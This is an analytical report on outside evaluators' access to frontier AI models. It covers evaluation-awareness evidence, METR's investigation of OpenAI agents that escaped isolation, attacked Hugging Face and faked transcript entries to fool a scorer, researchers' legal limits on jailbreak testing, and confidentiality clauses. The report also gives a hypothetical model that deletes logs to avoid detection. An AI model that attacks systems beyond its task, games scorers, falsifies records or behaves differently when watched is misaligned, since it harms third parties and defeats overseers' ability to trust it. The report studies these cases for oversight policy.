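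Apollo's best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages from o3's chain of thought in which the model considered whether it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview. Using tools for reading the model's internals, Anthropic found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%.

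Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness always affects black-box results. It asks developers for three things:

- the raw chain of thought, permission to train the model further, versions with weaker safeguards, and activations
- any controls the developer uses to make its model less aware of being tested
- the same access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it

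The o3 experiment is good evidence that a model's beliefs about being tested change what it does. But the researchers needed to edit the chain of thought, which a developer could permit without revealing activations. The Mythos Preview figures support the case for white-box access more directly, since someone reading only the model's words would have missed most of its awareness of being tested. But Anthropic produced these figures itself, with tools that can give wrong results. The false alarms in the sandbagging game and the poor results on unfamiliar lies are reasons to treat 6.5% as a rough estimate.

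The controls Apollo wants would address the weakness in the 3/*n* rule by reducing the share of tests that a model recognises. Anthropic suppressed signals of evaluation awareness inside Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. But changing a model's activations can produce misleading results. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, a control meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. If a fault appears only in the altered model, the evaluator should look for other evidence before reporting it.

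Apollo's demand for equal access is the most persuasive because it would hold even if black-box tools were better on average. When a developer cites an internal measurement as evidence that its model is safe, outsiders can't check the claim without a similar measurement. Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 partly because the model so often said it was in a test. Igor Ivanov guessed in a forum post, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, that Apollo did not have white-box access. If he was right, Anthropic could investigate this behavior of the model in a way that Apollo could not.

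This dispute matters legally because the EU code requires state-of-the-art evaluations of serious risks. Apollo Research wants regulators to count white-box access as state of the art when evaluators test for loss of control, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve that term for grey-box access. Current evidence favours grey-box access (AL2) as the general standard, because further training exposed hidden abilities that prompting missed, while white-box tools have yet to show a consistent advantage. It makes sense to require white-box access when a developer has itself relied on internal measurements, or when a model shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. Even evaluators with white-box access would miss some of the danger, because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, as Apollo argued in September 2026.

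Developers worry that deeper access will leak their secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients (measures of how small changes inside the model would affect its output) could help an attacker reconstruct parts of it. To limit these risks, Apollo expects evaluators to work in protected, isolated environments, but it leaves the details to later research.

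The comparison should start from what developers already expose. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can extract training data or copy a model's abilities through the ordinary APIs that developers sell to the public. The useful part of white-box access may also be small. In the lie-detection task, the probes received only an average of a layer's activations over the whole reply, compressed to 256 numbers. A developer could calculate this summary on its own servers and share only the result, which would reveal much less than the full activations. But unless the auditor could verify the calculation, it would have to trust the developer to run the right model on the right input.

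## Withholding raw records: the Hugging Face investigation

Even with deep access to a model, evaluators can only test its current behavior. They need records to find out what it did in the past, and the developer decides which ones to hand over. A log lists an agent's actions and when they happened, while a transcript also includes the instructions the agent received, the commands it ran, the results that came back and sometimes its chain of thought.

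The best-documented dispute over such records concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board during a hacking test in which the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what had happened. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

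### What a summary can hide

Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal the test answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave this as their goal in July. After working through the agents' chains of thought, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but they expected the program to reject answers obtained by cheating.

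A log of files taken from Hugging Face would fit either explanation. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the main motive.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. An AI tool classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled learning about the scorer as the main motive for roughly 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for roughly 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

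The investigation also showed how a summary can mislead. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. The AI tool that summarised the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second AI tool review the episode, and it suggested that the first tool might have overstated the problem.

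The investigators had to use some summaries because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). But they could check a doubtful summary against the transcripts, which they also had.

Raw records can also be false. At least 96 of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. The investigators noticed only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out subtler ones.

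### The seven questions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
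- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The others resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind. METR had also wanted to know whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the agreement excluded these questions. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

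The investigators could therefore say a lot about the agents but little about the company. In its own 37-page report, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that it learned of the breach about a week late (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But the investigators did not see this report before publication, and their remit did not include checking it. Forlini also found that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave the agents and the messages they sent one another. Hugging Face's own account, by contrast, included code and evidence from its systems.

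### Limits on dates

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said an agent first gained administrator access to the software hosting the message board on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to confirm the start date.

These dates are sensible for studying the attack on Hugging Face but less suitable for finding out where the behaviour came from or how far it went. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

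In practice the window was even narrower, because nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software and erased the earlier messages. That transcript, which they had requested, showed an agent discovering an existing message board on 26 June. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between that day and 6 July, but they had no records to check this against.

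The end date also limited one of METR's findings. METR found no sign that agents had rewritten earlier parts of their own transcripts by 13 July, but it could not rule out that they did so later, because agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems in the following days.

### Limits on which transcripts

A developer can also hand over many genuine records and still give a false impression by leaving others out. Suppose its agents have done 10,000 runs, of which 200 were harmful, and one system accounts for 1,000 of the runs and 100 of the harmful ones. If the developer leaves out that system's records, the evaluator sees 100 harmful runs among 9,000, a rate of 1.1% instead of 2%.

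Sampling more of the visible runs doesn't help. With a random sample of 100, the estimate would be too imprecise to rule out the true rate. With 900, the evaluator would typically get a 95% range of about 0.4% to 1.8%, which excludes the true rate. With all 9,000, it would have the exact rate for the visible runs, which still differs from the true rate. If the developer disclosed that 1,000 runs were missing, the evaluator could at least say that between 100 and 1,100 of the 10,000 were harmful, or 1% to 11%.

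A developer can create such a gap by accident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after the Hugging Face attack and reported that its models had broken into the systems of three companies. It later found that it had missed a set of sessions, which led it to a fourth incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

At OpenAI, the investigators' view of the records widened with each visit:

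| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated share of agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Not yet known |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Just over 90% |

The 30% refers to activity related to the attack, while the 90% refers to all activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. The 1.2 million entries amount to only about 70,000 messages and files because many entries were fragments of files.

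OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. This search finds agents that took part in the break-in but can miss those that planned or organised it. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and searched for every agent in the test that had interacted with the main message board.

To check the result against a separate record, the investigators took 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and probably identified the agent behind another six, leaving one unexplained. This test of completeness can reveal missing transcripts even when investigators don't know what those transcripts contain, but it would not detect a missing system that had left no messages on the board.

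The larger dataset changed the report. The investigators could now trace who had written and read each message, and so reconstruct the agents' joint projects. They also discovered the faked transcript entries on this visit, partly because of the larger dataset and partly because they ran a new search for tampering. And they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

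OpenAI had not planned to provide all this. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but said they were willing to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI took that option because collecting the data would have taken substantially longer. The next draft warned that the report might be missing important events. OpenAI then estimated the coverage itself, at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set.

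Being free to describe the gaps seems to have given the investigators some leverage, since METR says the last visit was meant to address the limitations they had noted. OpenAI deserves credit for responding. But if the report had come out after the first two days, as originally planned, the same three people would have given readers a much less informative account.

### The model they could not run

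About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the report calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could read the model's transcripts but could not prompt it. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use the model either.

Without access to the model, an investigator can't repeat the test with one condition changed. For instance, many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. An investigator with access to HPIM could give it only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated. Transcripts can show that agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat, but they are weaker evidence of what the same agents would have done with solvable ones.

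OpenAI had a good reason to restrict access to a model that had just helped break into another company. Its explanation suggests that it did not delete the model, so a supervised experiment on a computer with no network connection might still be possible. The experiment would need careful preparation because the original test was also supposed to be isolated.

The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack as the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. They relied on it for most of their analysis and used a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages by topic. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not catch Sol lying deliberately but was not confident that it would have detected such lies.

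### Thirty quotations

Permission to read a record doesn't always include permission to publish it. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets and using angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

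A paraphrase replaces the agent's wording with the investigator's interpretation, which matters most when the wording is ambiguous. One agent wrote about whether faked entries would help it pass the test. The passage was not among the thirty, and the investigators didn't paraphrase it either, because a paraphrase might have given "a false sense of precision". So readers learn that the agent seemed uncertain but can't judge for themselves whether it was.

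OpenAI may have worried that chains of thought would help competitors imitate its models or learn how it trains them. That concern could justify removing particular passages, but a limit on the number of quotations is harder to defend because it also excludes harmless passages.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It removed figures for how much computing the agents could use, some context about how it trained HPIM, and details of unexplained restarts that had erased parts of the transcripts. The investigators first estimated that restarts had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time on the board, then put the loss of actual activity at 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for thinking 7.5% was too high, which makes the calculation impossible to check.

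According to a redaction statement at the top of the report, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where the report notes otherwise. The parties had tried to agree on how to describe each redaction, and the statement covers any important redaction for which they could not agree on a description.

This statement can be much less reassuring in other cases. In November 2026, METR opened its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by saying that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of that report know they are relying heavily on METR's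 judgement.

But a redaction statement covers only what the evaluator saw. OpenAI never handed over the transcripts for the missing 70% of activity in early August, so their absence did not count as a redaction. An evaluator can truthfully report that the developer cut nothing important even after working from a poor selection of records. Readers also need a statement of how complete the records were, which METR provided separately.

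### Was the investigation independent?

The investigators thanked OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and for making nine researchers available during a busy period. They called the exercise an excellent precedent. By the last visit, OpenAI had also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which let them analyse the larger dataset in two days.

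In a footnote, they also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. OpenAI's feedback covered more than redactions and led to edits to the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

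Critics argued that such an investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, could redact the text and could decide whether to invite the same people again. Some also objected that three people were far too few, and that an investigation without HPIM or the earlier incidents could not explain why the agents behaved as they did. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported fears among researchers and evaluators that AI companies had too much influence over independent reviews because they could limit publication and control sensitive information.

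I think the critics are right about the terms, but that doesn't mean the findings are unreliable. The report includes plenty that is unflattering to OpenAI. It describes hundreds of agents joining an attack that they often recognised as outside their task, and almost none considering alerting a human. The investigators also described the flaws in their own methods at length, which makes it less likely that they hid a major one to please OpenAI.

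The footnote is still a problem because readers can't tell which judgment calls it refers to. An omitted example might matter much more than a softened adjective. The investigators could have reduced the doubt by giving an unedited draft to a trusted third party, who could say whether the editing had changed the overall impression.

Some critics thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned how much was out of scope. Apollo had refused to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 on similar grounds, but it expected to learn little in the time it had. The three investigators learned a great deal, and if they had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The result can accurately be called an independent analysis of records chosen by OpenAI, a description that doesn't imply an independent review of the company's conduct.

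### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

In late July, shortly before its work at OpenAI began, METR proposed more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to record incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents, across several companies, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

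An investigation would first establish what happened, including how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they would have done something worse. It would then look for the cause in training, and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. The access METR asked for goes well beyond what it received at OpenAI:

| Access METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
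| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour | None, as causes in training were out of scope |
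| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

Searching the training data could show how often agents had cheated in similar ways before, and whether they had earned a reward for it. A pattern of rewarded cheating would suggest a cause without proving it, since the same training might have produced the behaviour for another reason. The removal experiments, or ablations, are a stronger test. If a model trained with the suspect material misbehaves and one trained without it does not, the material probably contributed.

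Ablations are also the most expensive item on the list because they require more training. A developer could reasonably reserve them for the worst incidents or try them first on a smaller model, though a smaller model might not show the same behaviour. Running the original model and searching its training data should cost much less, so expense is a weaker reason to refuse either.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI fits the shorter kind. In September, Anthropic agreed to a fuller investigation of its own incidents. The Straits Times reported that METR would have eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agreed, and would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees would also be free to share confidential information with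 METR.

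## Testing without the company's permission

Most researchers have no agreement like METR's and test the product that customers use. The developer doesn't choose these researchers or decide when they test, and no contract lets it redact what they write. But it can close their accounts if they break its terms of use.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", get round rate limits, extract output automatically, or try to discover the models' "underlying components". These rules prohibit much of what an evaluator would want to do. Evaluators can only find out whether a safeguard holds by trying to get past it. Catching a rare failure can take tens of thousands of trials, which have to be automated. Coaxing a model into revealing its hidden chain of thought probably counts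 as trying to discover an underlying component.

OpenAI's API has a separate business agreement. In June 2025, it also banned bypassing safety measures, and it forbade customers to get around usage limits or transfer API keys. A research group therefore couldn't spread a large test over several accounts to escape the limit on each.

As of June 2026, Anthropic's terms of service forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" and conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, the second prohibition could cover an accurate report of a serious fault. A court might read it more narrowly, and the wording doesn't show that Anthropic has ever used it against a critic. But because Anthropic controls the account, a researcher has to worry about the company's reading before a court's.

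Anthropic's rules on computer attacks allow security research if the researcher owns the system, the system's owner has authorised the work, or the work is part of an authorised bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Since Claude belongs to Anthropic, anyone who wants to attack Claude itself still needs Anthropic's permission.

Other developers have similar rules. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibit abuse of the platform, and these clauses often cover breaching guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit research into how easily guardrails fail, even though such research is important. They also found it hard to tell which rules apply to Google's Gemini, because Google has separate terms for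 the Gemini API, its APIs in general and generative AI. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. They didn't interview researchers, so their comparison doesn't show how many projects these rules have stopped.

### Account bans

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared how seven companies treated independent researchers. They looked at bug bounties, legal protections, enforcement of usage rules and access to each company's main model. The table gives their findings on enforcement as of March 2024.

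| Company | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | In general terms | No |
| Inflection | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

None of the seven did all three. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers working in the public interest had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. They described only one case, to protect the other researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge whether the other bans were fair. In that case, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had tested Midjourney's image generator and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation.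 It gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

The evidence that bans deter research is mostly anecdotal. It comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, which leave out anyone who gave up on such work. The authors say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and they cite many published studies that broke through models' safeguards. The rules clearly don't stop this research altogether, but they seem to change what people study. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting, or chose milder attacks. Many preferred models such as Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and test without an account.

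Companies also run access programmes that give approved researchers free credits or deeper access. These programmes help the researchers who get in, but the company chooses who they are. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and say that others might never hear back. A company could easily address this suspicion by publishing its selection criteria, replying by a deadline and giving reasons for its decisions.

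Some policies have since changed. After reading an early draft of the study, OpenAI extended its legal protection for security researchers to cover research into model flaws and some academic work on safety. Anthropic later started a bounty for new jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that work universally and could expose dangers in areas such as biological weapons. But according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. The 2026 terms of OpenAI and Anthropic still contain the bans quoted above, so a researcher has to check whether a separate policy lifts them.

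### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Researchers who study social media had faced these obstacles earlier. The Ad Observatory at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It accused them of collecting data without permission and said it was protecting users' privacy in line with its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

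Two days later Samuel Levine, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the settlement had not forced it to ban the researchers.

Facebook's privacy objection was that the extension collected data about people who had never installed it. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names already appeared on their advertisements. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect users' private posts or information about their friends.

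Facebook's legal argument failed quickly because it relied on an agreement with the FTC, and the FTC disagreed. Even so, the FTC's letter did not require Facebook to restore the accounts. A researcher banned by an AI company is usually in a weaker position, because the company is interpreting its own terms and no outside authority is likely to correct it within two days.

### Anti-hacking and copyright law

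Researchers also fear lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who circumvents a technical lock on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to a person who tricks a chatbot with a prompt, but the risk is enough to worry a university's lawyers. Security researchers have faced claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

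In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not help someone who tests a model for racial bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

Security researchers had already won an exemption from Section 1201. In 2023 the US Copyright Office received a petition for another, to cover research into bias in generative AI, and supporters argued that it should also cover other research on trustworthiness. The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The office reasoned that the obstacles to this research came from the companies' control of their platforms, and that an exemption wouldn't remove them. The Librarian rules on these exemptions every three years, so the next ruling is due in October 2027.

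The refusal to grant a copyright exemption left researchers exposed to a legal risk, but the reasoning behind it is largely right. A company can close a researcher's account without going to court, and an exemption would not restore it.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want companies to remove both obstacles through a legal and technical safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under set rules.

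In the legal half, the company promises not to threaten or sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It agrees to treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, to make no claim under Section 1201, and to waive the terms of use that would forbid the research. If somebody else sues a researcher, the company will state that the research was done in good faith. These promises don't protect researchers from criminal charges, which only the state can rule out.

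The technical half protects researchers' accounts. The company promises not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests, and to restore accounts it has wrongly suspended. It also offers independent review of applications for access, and a way to appeal.

In return, researchers must stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They must also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

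Someone has to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved this decision to their own "sole discretion", which makes the promise worth little to a researcher with an embarrassing finding. Under the proposal, a researcher who was sued could defend their conduct in court. For decisions about accounts, Longpre and colleagues suggest two methods. A company could let universities or non-profits approve researchers and answer for any misuse of the access they give out. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans with the company, which would then handle a suspicious account as follows:

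1. The researcher registers in advance, giving their API key, institution, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test.
2. If the company's monitoring flags the account, the company looks for a registration. If it finds none, it may suspend the account.
3. If it finds one, it checks that the institution is recognised, that the activity fits the plan, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules.
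4. If the company still has concerns, it may suspend the account, but it must explain why to the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within about 30 days.

### Telling a researcher from an attacker

The developers' best reply is that a researcher and an attacker look alike in the logs. Both try hundreds of prompts to make a model explain something dangerous, and an attacker can claim to be doing research. If a company exempted everyone who made that claim from enforcement, its safeguards would be much weaker.

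Registration gives the company information that isn't in the logs. Suppose monitoring flags 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to researchers. If the company spares everyone who claims to be a researcher, and a tenth of the others lie, 990 impostors keep their access along with the 100 researchers. If it spares only people whom a university has vouched for, and one in a thousand of the others passes anyway, about ten impostors remain. But if 40 of the researchers have no university to vouch for them, the company still bans those 40. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real trade-off. Southen, an artist working independently, might well have failed the test in step 3.

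Registration also gives the company advance notice of what a researcher is looking for. A dishonest developer could give a registered account a better-behaved model, and the researcher might never notice. A third party could prevent this by holding the registrations and confirming a researcher's registration only after the company has flagged the account.

After-the-fact review can help people without an institution, as long as a mistake would do little harm. If someone gets a model to produce racist text and later turns out not to be a researcher, the company has lost little by leaving the account open, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen. Developers are right to vet people first for the most dangerous topics, and perhaps to make them work in a controlled environment. That doesn't justify forbidding uninvited tests for bias, plagiarism or lies to customers.

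The current bans are also a poor defence against attackers, who can open new accounts under false names. Researchers publish under their own names and may need their accounts for other work, so the threat of a ban probably deters them more than it deters criminals.

### Reporting a flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three, including Anthropic's, allowed anonymous reports. Nine, including the bug bounties of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, allowed some form of public disclosure, so bounties do not always require permanent silence. OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content had no provision for public disclosure.

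Even when researchers have to stay silent only temporarily, the developer may release a better model before they can publish. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a researcher who reported a flaw in Opus 4.5 on its first day and waited 90 days would have published after Opus 4.6 came out. The delay makes sense for an ordinary software bug, because the company can fix it before criminals learn of it. It makes less sense when a model is biased or deceives its users, since publishing the fault gives an attacker little help and lets users protect themselves sooner. If a bounty requires silence until the company has fixed the flaw, the researcher may never be able to publish, because some faults in models have no known fix.

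The required information also differs across the 12 systems. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have to report it to each company separately.

*FLARE-AI* presents a single form for reporting flaws in AI systems. Its design drew on consultations between June and August 2025 with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form has only six required fields and shows further questions depending on the answers. The person reporting a flaw can send the same report to several developers, security organisations and public databases, or download it without sending it. A developer would find it harder to hide a flaw that had also been reported to its competitors and a public database.

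Some findings are still legally risky to report or even to look for. In many places it is a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, whatever the purpose, and a company's promise not to sue doesn't prevent prosecution. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on such material. Testing is still needed, because users of xAI's Grok were generating sexualised images of women and children around the start of 2026. Davidson and colleagues observe that users, rather than xAI's own checks, apparently raised the alarm. An independent researcher who wanted to check whether xAI had fixed the problem would need legal protection from the state as well as permission from the company.

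## Contracts that let the company approve or redact reports

Evaluators who want to test a model before its release usually sign a non-disclosure agreement, a promise to keep the company's information secret. The agreement may also give the company the right to review their report before they publish it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) ends with excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. These excerpts are the best public evidence of how such contracts are worded.

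### The clauses OpenAI published

The definition of confidential information covers the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own "Work Product", and anything about OpenAI that the evaluator learns through the work. The evaluator must keep all of this in "strict confidence" and use it only to do the work for OpenAI. The definition excludes information that is already public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it received from someone entitled to share it.

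This non-disclosure agreement is broader than people usually expect, because it covers what an outsider finds out as well as what the company tells them. Its terms are also confidential, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's consent to explain that the contract had kept something out of its report.

A separate clause lets evaluators use their work for research, academic publication and education if the use is not commercial, if it discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and if OpenAI reviews and approves the text in writing. The evaluator's work product is itself confidential, so publishing any of it requires OpenAI's permission. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to reply.

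The same clause makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with anything the evaluator discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date. The definition includes "versions and snapshots", so an early checkpoint stays non-public even after OpenAI releases the finished model.

Another, more generous excerpt lifts confidentiality from non-commercial research on any version that OpenAI has made generally available. It also ends confidentiality two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

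The evaluator is the "Receiving Party" in this excerpt but the "Supplier" in the others, so this excerpt probably comes from a different contract. OpenAI describes all the excerpts as illustrative. Some evaluators may therefore have no two-year limit.

### An unfavourable finding on an unreleased model

Suppose an evaluator runs an early checkpoint of an OpenAI model 2,000 times in March. In 60 runs, or 3%, the model deletes log entries that record its mistakes. In 40 of those 60, the reason stated in its chain of thought is to avoid detection. OpenAI releases a later version of the model in May.

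With OpenAI's written approval, the evaluator could publish all of this at any time. The table shows what it could do without approval.

| Time | What the evaluator could do without OpenAI's approval |
|---|---|
| March, before the release | Publish nothing about the finding |
| May, after the release | Test the released version and publish those results, but not the results from the checkpoint |
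| Two years after the test | Publish the original results, except for trade secrets, if its contract has the two-year limit |
| If a court orders disclosure | Give the evidence to the court, after trying to limit the disclosure and letting OpenAI take part |

OpenAI confirmed in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that evaluators may publish without its approval if they independently test the deployed model. They need its approval to publish results from before release.

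Testing the released version is the evaluator's most practical option, but it may not reproduce the finding. If later training removed the behaviour, the evaluator will find nothing and still can't reveal what it saw in March. The public then won't learn that OpenAI's training had produced a model that hid its mistakes, or be able to ask whether OpenAI's staff were using that model at the time. If the behaviour persists, the evaluator can report the deletions but will struggle to show they were deliberate without the raw chain of thought.

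On a strict reading, even the new test might break the contract. The contract lets the evaluator use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI, and the evaluator would be using the March result to decide what to look for in May. OpenAI's survey answer suggests that it doesn't read the clause this way, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the evaluator to ask OpenAI first.

If OpenAI released the checkpoint the evaluator had tested, its outputs would no longer come from a non-public model. But the original results would still be work product, and the evaluator would still need approval under the clause on research publications. Individual agreements may be less restrictive. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public.

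The two-year limit comes too late to help most users of the model. OpenAI went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 in 14 months, so it will probably have replaced the model by then. The start of the two years is also unclear, because the clause counts from the disclosure of the information, which makes sense for a document OpenAI handed over but not for a result the evaluator produced. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the 3% figure was a trade secret. It would have a better case for the chains of thought, since it cited intellectual property when it limited quotations from them in the Hugging Face report.

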